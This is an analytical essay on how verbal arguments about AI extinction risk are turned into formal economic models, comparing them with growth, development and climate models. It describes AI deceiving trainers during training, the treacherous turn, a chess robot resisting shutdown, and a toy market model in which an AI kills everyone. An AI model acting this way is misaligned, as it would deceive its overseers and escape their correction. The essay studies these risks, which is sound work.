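# What gets lost when an AI risk argument becomes a quantitative model

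## The verbal case for AI risk, and how a consideration drops out of a model

People who worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, including human extinction, first argued their case in prose. Since about 2013, economists, computer scientists and forecasters have rewritten parts of it as formal models. Some models add a yearly chance of extinction to an equation for economic growth. Others treat an AI system as an employee whose aims differ from the employer's. Still others simulate competition among many AI systems or project how fast computing power will grow.

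A formal model is a set of variables, equations and parameters from which conclusions follow by derivation or simulation. Anyone can check the derivation, change a number to see what happens, and compare the output with data. This is much of the reason critics such as the economist Tyler Cowen have asked for a formal model of AI risk. But a consideration left out of the equations has no effect on the model's conclusions, however important it was in the verbal argument.

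### The argument in five claims

The verbal case has no canonical version. Most versions draw on some or all of these claims:

1. AI systems may improve themselves, or otherwise jump in ability.
2. Their aims may not be the ones their developers or users intended.
3. Those aims may change over time.
4. A system may hide its aims, abilities or actions from its overseers.
5. It may do something that nobody can reverse.

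The claim about self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage with this condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which proposes a formal treatment of Good's idea, quotes the same passage but ends the quotation just before the condition.

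An intelligence explosion would be a discontinuity, meaning a jump or change of kind in AI ability or behaviour that earlier trends would not have predicted. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce the idea of a runaway process, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level climbed without a plateau, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Fermi expected the climb because he understood uranium atoms, but a forecaster with only the graph of past neutron levels would have expected another plateau. So whether something counts as a discontinuity depends on which trend the forecaster was following and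 what produced that trend.

A jump in ability need not be bad. Yudkowsky himself holds that the outcome would depend on the system's goals. The case for risk therefore also involves misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) explains how this could happen without a programming error. Developers choose a score, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until it scores well, so the developers never write the network's aims into it directly. Suppose they reward a system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" then earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the trained system may navigate expertly to the furniture.

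In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals would still tend to protect themselves and gather resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot that, if capable enough, would resist being switched off because it could then win no more games.

Even if training produced the intended aims, they might not last. Goal drift is a change over time in what AI systems pursue, through training, long operation or selection among systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes several ways it can happen. A single system can change as it keeps adapting to its surroundings. A means can also become an end. Some people who want money for what it buys come to want money itself, and a system that learns from reward could come to seek power in the same way. Or competition can favour systems with certain aims until those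 aims dominate the population, even if no individual system changes.

Omohundro, by contrast, argues that a system able to foresee the effects of altering itself will guard its present goals, because a future version with other goals would serve the present ones badly. Both views can be right about different systems. Omohundro has in mind a system with clear goals and enough self-knowledge to protect them, and he grants that even this system could make a change that subtly shifts its goals. His argument also doesn't rule out selection changing which goals are common in a population of systems.

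Goal drift is also hard to measure, which makes it a poor candidate for a variable in a model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave AI agents a goal in a simulated investment fund, such as cutting emissions, and then exposed them to news and emails that favoured profit. They scored drift as the fall in the share of the budget going to stocks that matched the goal, compared with a run without that pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. This works because every stock either matches the goal or doesn't. For settings without such a clear division, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still lack a general criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as an agent reordering its priorities when new intelligence arrives.

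An AI system deceives its overseers when it acts to give them a false picture of its aims, abilities or actions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B. It runs five times, twice in training and three times afterwards, and it knows the rules. If it heads for B during training, the training procedure changes its aim to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and reaches B three times afterwards. Under these rules, pretending gets the robot to B more often whenever more than one run follows training.

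Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive behaviour. The system must have an aim that extends past the next adjustment of its parameters, be able to model what its trainers are selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. They treat whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions. Still, the grid shows that deception is precise enough to treat mathematically.

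Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined in *Superintelligence* (2014) how people might come to trust a dangerous AI. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents. Engineers make them smarter and the accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general system then passes every test in an isolated environment, and its developers let it out, with disastrous results for them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. The system need not have planned this long in advance. A system told to make its sponsor happy might do so by being useful and charming until it works out how to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

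If by then the system has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, attempts to stop it fail. Hubinger and colleagues describe a less dramatic route to the same point, which they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. People can probably recover from the first few systems that turn on them, but as they hand more of a complicated world to automated systems, they lose the ability to recover if many fail at once.

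The argument depends mostly on how the claims combine. Deception matters because developers can correct a misaligned system if they notice it in time, and irreversibility matters because they can learn from a failure if they survive it. A model that keeps one claim and drops the related ones may therefore lose more of the argument than its author intended.

### What a model keeps

A famous model from outside AI shows the parts. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, published in 1956, imagined an economy that makes its output from capital and labour. People save a constant fraction s of output, which adds to the stock of capital, and the labour force grows at a constant rate n. With r for capital per worker and F(r, 1) for output per worker, Solow derived

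dr/dt = sF(r, 1) − nr

With diminishing returns to capital, the ratio of capital to labour, r, rises when it is low and falls when it is high, so the economy settles into steady growth. An earlier model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar implied that even the slightest slip in the savings rate would bring growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow dropped their assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions but kept all the others, and this instability disappeared.

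Solow wrote that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true," and he called an assumption "crucial" only if the conclusions depend sensitively on it. The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted in a Cato Institute review, calls an assumption critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would produce a substantively different conclusion. The same test works for omissions, which matter if restoring them changes the conclusion. Every model of AI risk leaves out nearly everything, so a list of omissions is not a criticism until someone shows that at least one of them matters.

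### Four ways of dropping out

Sometimes a consideration drops out because the model has no variable for it. Solow's model leaves out scarce land, which he notes would have brought decreasing returns. Yudkowsky finds a similar gap in an early model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers running emulations of human brains do the work of skilled people. In Hanson's model, the world economy doubles within months, but nothing is smarter than a human, so the model can't be used to predict what a smarter designer would build.

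A modeller can also include the consideration and hold it constant, as Solow did with the savings rate. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) sets up a game in which a superintelligent system wants zinc for paperclips and either buys it from humans or steals it. The system is misaligned, since it gives human welfare no weight. It prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. This ranking never changes, so the model leaves out goal drift.

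A modeller may also fold several considerations into one number. In work on extinction risk, that number is usually a hazard rate, the probability per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% might combine the risks from hidden aims, a sudden jump in ability and accidents. These call for different remedies, and nobody can tell from the 1% alone whether better monitoring would lower it. Thompson makes a related complaint that economists who weigh AI-driven growth against extinction assume a misaligned superintelligence will do harm, without examining its incentives.

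His own paper, though, raises one consideration in the text and leaves it out of the model. The opening pages warn that advanced systems are likely to have strong incentives to hide how aligned they are during training. In the game that follows, the humans know what the system wants and see what it has done before they decide whether to punish it. The result therefore does not cover deceptive systems, although a reader could easily assume from the warning that it does.

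Simplification can still be reasonable. Yudkowsky deliberately set AI preferences aside and summarised the debate about them separately. He wanted to know how fast a system could improve itself if it tried, apart from whether it would want to and whether anyone would stop it. He feared that if these questions were mixed, people would argue in circles, dismissing an intelligence explosion because monitors would prevent it, then dismissing the failure of the monitors because an explosion was impossible. He also acknowledged that predicting real outcomes might require putting some of these issues back.

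The most important question about an error in a model, for the model's later use, is whether evidence can correct it. If a modeller sets the hazard at 0.1% a year and the truth is 5%, the model has a wrong parameter value, which can be raised as evidence comes in. But if the danger is zero while a system is too weak to win and close to certain afterwards, no constant yearly rate can describe it. A model that assumes a constant rate then has a structural omission, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent this possibility. The possibility lies outside the model's hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds to which the model can give any probability, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero.

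### Twenty quiet years

In a made-up example, advanced AI has been in use for twenty years without a catastrophe. An analyst initially thought the world was equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, or dangerous, with a 5% chance. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, in the safe world and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, in the dangerous one. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to weight each hypothesis by the chance it gave to what happened, which lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.98), or about 27%.

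We can add a third hypothesis, as likely at the outset as each of the others, in which the system behaves well until it can win and cannot win within twenty years. Under this hypothesis, twenty quiet years are certain.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of 20 quiet years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 0.1% a year | 33% | 98% | 42% |
| Openly dangerous, 5% a year | 33% | 36% | 15% |
| Behaves well until it can win | 33% | 100% | 43% |

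The probability of danger, counting both dangerous worlds, falls only from 67% to about 58%. If the system still could not win after a hundred quiet years, it would be about 53%, while the estimate of the analyst with two hypotheses would be below 1%.

Part of the gap arises because two of the three hypotheses are now dangerous, which raises the initial probability of danger. If we remove that effect by keeping the initial probability at 50% and splitting it evenly between the open kind and the patient kind, twenty quiet years bring it down to 41%, compared with 27% for the analyst with two hypotheses. The narrower set of hypotheses makes the same record look more reassuring.

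A sceptic can fairly reply that the patient system was given a third of the probability without justification, and that anyone could invent a similar hypothesis about any technology. The starting probability matters a great deal. If the patient system starts at 1% and the other hypotheses share the rest equally, the probability of danger after twenty years is 28%, barely different from the answer without it. So leaving it out is harmless if it starts at 1%, but a serious omission if it starts at a third. More quiet years cannot show which starting probability is nearer the truth, because a safe system and a patient one produce almost the same record. Evidence on the three conditions for deception could help, starting with whether real systems can tell what their trainers are selecting for.

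## The demand for a formal model, and what other fields lost and gained by formalizing

Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of AI risk in May 2023 on EconTalk, an economics podcast. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that after some twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". People who feared COVID or climate change, he said, could point to models, some of them tested against data, which anyone could examine and accept or reject. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that transcribes these remarks, also links to a prediction market on whether he would acknowledge such a model by that October.

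According to the show's summary, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain danger. Some of those people suspected that no model would change his mind.

### The replies

Some people answered that models already existed, citing Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computing power would suffice for transformative AI, Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI would then improve, and Robin Hanson's older work on automation. But those models end with a transformed economy, and Cowen was asking about the step from powerful AI to catastrophe. He may not dispute the economic transformation, since he signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

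Others thought a model would be pointless, either because the conceptual case was simple enough without one or because a modeller could choose assumptions to get any answer. The second objection weakens the first, because if reasonable assumptions can lead to opposite answers, the conceptual case depends on those assumptions too and isn't so simple. A commenter on the forum post had a better objection, that nobody knows what preferences an advanced AI would start with or how they would change, so writing equations would only give the appearance of knowledge.

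Another commenter built a rough simulation anyway. In it, alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not evidence. So deception could be modeled quite quickly, but there were no data on how fast either ability grows.

### A market where one trader can kill the rest

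A blogger worried about AI risk took up the challenge with a deliberately basic economic model. It starts from a textbook market with n consumers, m goods and no production. Consumer i begins with a quantity eᵢⱼ of each good j and always prefers more of every good, though each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. The consumers trade at prices pⱼ, and each buys the best bundle they can afford.

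Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it chooses whether to kill the other consumers and take their goods (k = 1) or leave them alone (k = 0). If x₁ⱼ is the amount of good j that the AI ends up with, its budget is

Σⱼ pⱼx₁ⱼ = (1 − k) Σⱼ pⱼe₁ⱼ + k Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ

With k = 1, the right-hand side is the value of everything in the economy. The blogger proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI more utility. Sparing the humans at best gives the AI the same utility, which happens when it would have got everything it wanted anyway.

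The blogger admits that adding the choice of k feels almost like cheating. Traders in most economic models don't murder each other, because the modeller gives them no way to do it. The blogger hoped the model would make sceptics name the assumption they reject. Sceptics might think that an AI could not kill everyone, that its developers would choose safer goals, or that real systems don't maximise a utility function.

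I think the model helps with that, partly because its assumptions are easy to challenge. It assumes that killing humans takes no resources and always works. Suppose instead that there is one good, the AI owns 10 of the 100 units, and an attack either wins it the rest or leaves it with nothing. If its utility is the square root of what it consumes, it attacks only when its chance of success is above √10/√100, or about 32%. A reader of the post objected that living humans could also go on producing things the AI wants to buy. Allowing for either possibility can reverse the result, so these assumptions are crucial in Solow's sense.

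The model keeps misalignment and irreversibility from the verbal argument. It leaves out goal drift, deception and any jump in ability, because its AI has fixed goals, has nothing to hide, and can win from the start.

### The factory that economists couldn't model

Economists have been turning verbal arguments into models for much longer. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Krugman describes a good argument that the profession lost for a generation in the process.

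In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed workers into one large shoe factory. By itself the factory would probably lose money, because the market for its shoes would be too small. If many industries opened factories together, their workers would buy one another's products, and all the factories could profit. A poor country might therefore stay poor until a coordinated "Big Push" started its industrialization.

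The argument depends on increasing returns to scale, meaning that large factories produce more cheaply than small ones. Otherwise someone could build a small shoe factory. But increasing returns tend to produce firms large enough to influence prices, and until the 1970s economists mostly knew how to model economies with firms too small to do so. Krugman thinks a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's could not have been published after 1970. When he was a student, such ideas seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

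He compares this to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps had badly drawn coastlines, but they showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with regions of men whose mouths were in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards, they stopped accepting second-hand reports. By the eighteenth century the coastline was excellent, but the interior was nearly empty because mapmakers had removed real rivers and cities along with the monsters.

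In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally published a formal model of the Big Push. In Krugman's simplified version, a traditional worker makes one unit of a good. A modern firm needs F workers before it can make anything and another c workers for each unit, and it pays them w times the traditional wage. Competition from traditional producers keeps the price of each unit at one traditional wage.

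Suppose there are 100 workers available for each good, F = 40 and c = 0.4. A firm that modernises alone can sell only the 100 units people already buy. It needs 80 workers to make them, so it profits if 80w is less than 100, or w is below 1.25. If every firm modernises, the 100 workers in each industry make 150 units, which people can buy because their incomes have risen. Each firm then profits if w is below 1.5. So when w is between 1.25 and 1.5, the country stays poor unless firms modernise together. When w is below 1.25, firms modernise without a push, and when it is above 1.5, modernising is unprofitable even if every firm does it.

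The verbal argument had made it sound as if poor countries must be in a trap, but in the model that depends on numbers somebody could measure. The model also showed that a trap can arise without foolish investors or cultural barriers, which many people had assumed were necessary.

Krugman helped bring increasing returns back into economics, so he has some reason to like a story in which modellers eventually put things right. The Nobel Prize (2008) committee's background paper describes the same gap in the study of cities. By the 1950s there was a substantial literature on how scale and transport costs draw industry together, but no well-articulated models to support it. (The committee was explaining why it had given Krugman the prize, so this isn't quite independent evidence.)

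I doubt that missing technique is the whole explanation. The 1989 model, as Krugman presents it, takes three pages, two equations and a diagram, and he wonders whether someone could have written it in 1955.

George Akerlof, another Nobel laureate, argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that the profession rewards "hard" work, meaning precise and quantitative work, so economists neglect important questions that they can only approach in a "soft" way. Referees find precise papers easier to judge than important ones, and the subject attracts people who like mathematics. In slides for a 2017 talk, Akerlof warned that if economists define their method as simple models and statistics, they will turn to problems that are easy to pursue. He counts the failure to predict the financial crisis among the consequences.

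If he is right, a neglected question may stay neglected even after someone invents the necessary tools. His claim is difficult to test because nobody can count the papers that economists didn't write. But it is consistent with the early formal work on AI risk, since a yearly chance of extinction, as in Charles Jones's growth models, is much easier to add to existing equations than goal drift is.

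### Climate models and the worst outcomes

Cowen gave climate change as one example of a fear with proper models behind it. Five years earlier, he had posted a much less favourable view of such models on his blog, Marginal Revolution. *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck, an economist at MIT, as writing that economists don't even know the correct equations, let alone the parameters. Cowen didn't contradict himself, because he was asking for models people could inspect, whether or not they were good.

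These models link greenhouse gas emissions to warming, and warming to lost output. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A US government working group ran three of them and arrived at $21 a ton, which it later raised to $33. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, notes that opinions on the cost range from about $10 to $200 a ton and calls the models "close to useless" for analysing policy.

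Much of the range comes from disagreement about how to value the future. Pindyck's harsher criticism is of the damage function, the formula that turns warming into economic loss. In DICE, a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, warming of T degrees Celsius multiplies output by

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

No economic theory implies this formula. Modellers choose π₁ and π₂ so that two to four degrees of warming reduces output by a few percent, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had surveyed models of the same kind to get it. Analysts then use the formula for warming of five or seven degrees, where Pindyck thinks the results are meaningless.

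Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, prefers a different formula at high temperatures, exp(−βT²). If we set both formulas to a 2% loss at 2.5 degrees, with π₁ at zero, they differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point below 2.5 degrees. At 20 degrees, Weitzman's formula gives a loss of 73% and the other gives 57%. Data from mild warming can't tell us which to use, just as twenty years without an incident can't tell us whether an AI system is safe or waiting to cause harm.

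From a rough reading of 22 scientific studies, Weitzman estimated that if governments acted only gradually, there was about a 5% chance of more than ten degrees of warming within two centuries or so, and about a 1% chance of more than twenty. He called these numbers wildly uncertain. He also found that when the IPCC plotted the studies together, it had rescaled every curve to give zero probability above ten degrees.

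Weitzman's dismal theorem explains why it matters so much where the modeller cuts off the curve. People who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data should give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. Larger disasters are less likely, but they leave people poorer, which makes each extra unit of consumption more valuable, and this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra unit in the future therefore grows without limit, unless the modeller assumes a minimum level of consumption.

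Weitzman tied his floor to a number λ, which measures how much consumption a society would give up to lower its risk of destruction. With λ at 1,000 and a standard degree of risk aversion, it would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If I instead use λ = 100, roughly the figure economists use for a single human life, his formulas give 33%, and no data can determine which λ is right for a whole civilisation.

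Nordhaus stressed that the theorem holds only under certain conditions, including strong risk aversion. Other economists pointed out that the infinity disappears if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. Weitzman agreed, but replied that the result then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set, and I think he was right about that.

### Putting tipping points back

Early climate models also mostly left out tipping points, where a small push can set off a change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) combined other researchers' models of eight tipping points into a single model. Across 10,000 runs of their main version, including the tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon from $52.03 to $64.80 a ton. More than half of the increase came from methane frozen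 under the ocean. Dieback of the Amazon rainforest added 0.1% to the cost, and two of the eight tipping points lowered it slightly.

The size of the effect depended on other assumptions:

| Version of the model | Average increase from tipping points |
|---|---|
| Main version | 24.5% |
| Higher risk aversion | 58.2% |
| Warming slows growth, with no separate effect on the level of output | 87.0% |
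| All uncertainties combined | 42.8% |

With all uncertainties combined, the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs. But in the version where warming's only effect is to slow growth, the cost was in the thousands of dollars. On these numbers, the choice between damage to output and damage to growth matters far more than the missing tipping points. I doubt anyone could have worked that out without a formal model.

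Some researchers dispute the numbers. Undark (2016) reported on a study, led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, which found that tipping points made the US government's estimate too low, perhaps several times too low. Keen, Lenton and colleagues later attacked the 2021 results in a letter, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. They single out the finding that at six degrees of warming, tipping points reduce consumption by only about another 1.4%. The Earth was last that warm some 40 million years ago. They also argue that a quadratic curve is too smooth to represent tipping at all.

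The point about curves is only partly fair. Dietz and his co-authors used a quadratic to summarise their simulation results and took another from an older model for a side check, but they modelled the tipping points separately. The 1.4% figure is harder to defend, because the model counts the loss of the Amazon as about five years' worth of carbon emissions and leaves out the species and the rainfall. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues maintain that the modelling is informative even if the estimates are probably a lower bound.

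### How long the loss lasts, and who pays for it

Development economics took 46 years to recover the Big Push. Climate economics recovered tipping points sooner but less completely, because a modeller could add one only if it affected something already in the model, such as temperature or sea level. Deception might return to AI risk models in the same way, as an error rate in monitoring that leaves out how a system may behave well because it knows someone is watching.

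A 46-year wait is also more dangerous in some subjects than in others. Development economists could find their mistake in 1989 and continue their work. If the verbal case for AI risk is right about irreversibility, people may not be able to recover from a mistake they find that late.

It is less clear how much harm the omissions did in the meantime. Krugman thinks the models without increasing returns shaped much of development policy through the World Bank, but he doubts that policy would have been much better otherwise. In climate economics, the government's figure went straight into policy analysis. Yet even Pindyck saw a case for a carbon tax of $21 or $33 a ton as a rough start. It would establish that carbon has a cost, and governments could revise it later. A poor estimate can be better than acting as if the cost were zero. The harm comes when people also treat whatever the model leaves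 out as zero. Weitzman objected to studies that did this by cutting off the worst outcomes.

Modellers have a good reply, which is that verbal arguments leave things out too, and readers have more trouble noticing. Krugman says that writers who claim to do without models are using metaphors, which are models they haven't examined. Nobody reading about the shoe factory in 1943 could see the range of wages for which the argument works. Likewise, the claim that "most goals would lead an AI to kill everyone" mentions only goals, but the blogger's equations show that it also depends on the cost of killing and the chance of success. This reply has some support inside the field. Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports Garfinkel's view that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the amount of effort people were basing on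 them.

I accept most of this reply, but it applies only to the assumptions a modeller writes down. A reader of the blogger's model can see that it assumes killing has no downside, but the equations leave out deception, so the reader has to think of that unaided. Even Krugman, who advises modellers to look for good ideas that nobody has formalised, says he can't think of any.

Pindyck suggests using a much simpler model for climate catastrophe. He would ask economists and climate scientists for plausible probabilities of disasters of various sizes, as analysts did for nuclear war during the Cold War. He would then use these numbers, which everyone would know were guesses, to calculate what it would be worth to avoid the disasters.

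## Growth models that treat misalignment as a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the probability of disaster as given and calculates how much of that risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. The probability is a single number, δ, and the model gives the best decision for whatever value of δ the reader believes. Pindyck suggested roughly the same approach for climate catastrophe.

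### When to switch it off

Suppose AI raises economic growth to a rate g, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society picks the number of years, T. If consumption per person is 1 today, it ends up at e^(gT), provided anyone is alive to consume, and the chance of that is e^(−δT). (To keep the algebra simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever.)

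Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so he needs to know how good life is now by comparison. A typical American figure for the value of a year of life is $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, utility today is then u₀ = 6, and after T years of AI it is u₀ + gT. Society should choose T to maximise

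e^(−δT)(u₀ + gT)

One more year adds g to the survivors' utility, but it also brings a chance δ of losing everything they have, which is u₀ + gT. The two balance when δ(u₀ + gT) = g, so

T = 1/δ − u₀/g

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. With δ = 2%, T is minus ten years, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", and nobody knows how to measure the one-percentage-point difference that changes the answer from forty years to none.

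He also tries utility functions in which extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for log utility. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Utility is still 6 today, but it never reaches 7, however rich people become. The stopping rule becomes 7c − 1 = g/δ. With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, people should stop when c reaches 11/7, a gain of 57%. That takes about 4.5 years and leaves a 96% chance of survival.

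The ceiling on utility explains the difference. If life today is worth 6 and life with unlimited wealth is worth at most 7, then no amount of consumption can justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. By the same logic, poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. At δ = 2%, the average American would not start the AI even with γ = 2, but by the same formula someone who lives on half as much would run it for more than five years.

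### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table puts his numbers for γ = 2 into his formula for the value of the future.

| Future | Value | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| AI, 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
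| AI, infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth, half the death rate | 458 | 29.0% |

Infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth, because both bring people close to maximum utility, which they would have approached later anyway at 2% growth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and each added year is lived at nearly full utility, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Jones writes that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units".

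Discounting the future less sharpens this contrast. The acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while people live longer. But he gets a similar result without population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

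Medicine matters far more here than whether growth is 10% or infinite, but none of the five claims in the verbal case mentions it. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is could still disagree about building it, because only one of them expects it to cure cancer.

### Paying to lower the risk

In the first paper, people can only accept the risk or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount for Covid, so the comparison shows only that people have paid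 this much before.

Jones's main argument uses the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend depends on how well the spending reduces the risk. In his central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

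Changing one assumption at a time moves the best amount to spend between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. The low figure comes from assuming that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the high one from counting a future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

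I find the argument for spending at least some money on safety more convincing than any of the percentages. It counts only people already alive, so it doesn't need the huge numbers of future people common in arguments about extinction. The percentages depend on how effective safety spending is, which nobody has measured.

### Growing through the danger

In Jones's stopping model, the danger ends when people stop. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner doubt that this is true of technology in general. Their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) begins with a hazard that depends on a civilisation's level of technology. If one stage carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation that spends 100 years there has a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and one that spends 50 years there has a 4.9% chance. If it stays forever, catastrophe is certain. So if a safer stage lies ahead, moving faster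 lowers the total risk, even if the hazard rises for a while.

They also give a reason to expect a safer stage. In their model the hazard is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they choose a lower x. The hazard first rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, the same condition that made Jones's planner cautious.

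In the worked example, faster technological progress improves the chance of long-term survival only modestly. With a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, that chance is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points.

The result also depends on what causes the hazard. If the danger comes from each new step in technology, and each step is equally dangerous however fast people take it, then speed makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's model of AI makes this assumption. They also give an example in which safety improves as time passes, so that the hazard after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and extinction is certain.

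This last case seems the most relevant to AI. A commenter on an early draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cited Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, general progress would speed up the danger more than the protection. The paper's main result assumes that safety policy responds optimally to new technology, and according to the paper, a bad enough policy failure could reverse that result. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), still holds that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero. That is a useful reply to the assumption that stopping all progress would be safe, but it doesn't tell us whether to speed up AI in particular.

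### Learning from the absence of disaster

The models so far give the planner the right formula for the hazard. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society find out whether a technology is dangerous. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that the new one will lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a rate λ per year. Sectors using it would then suffer damage, and with probability η a sector would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely:

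dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The best policy is to begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and typically accelerates. Surprisingly, if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its potential for harm grows with its usefulness, and a short delay gives up little compared with the long future of fast growth that a disaster could spoil.

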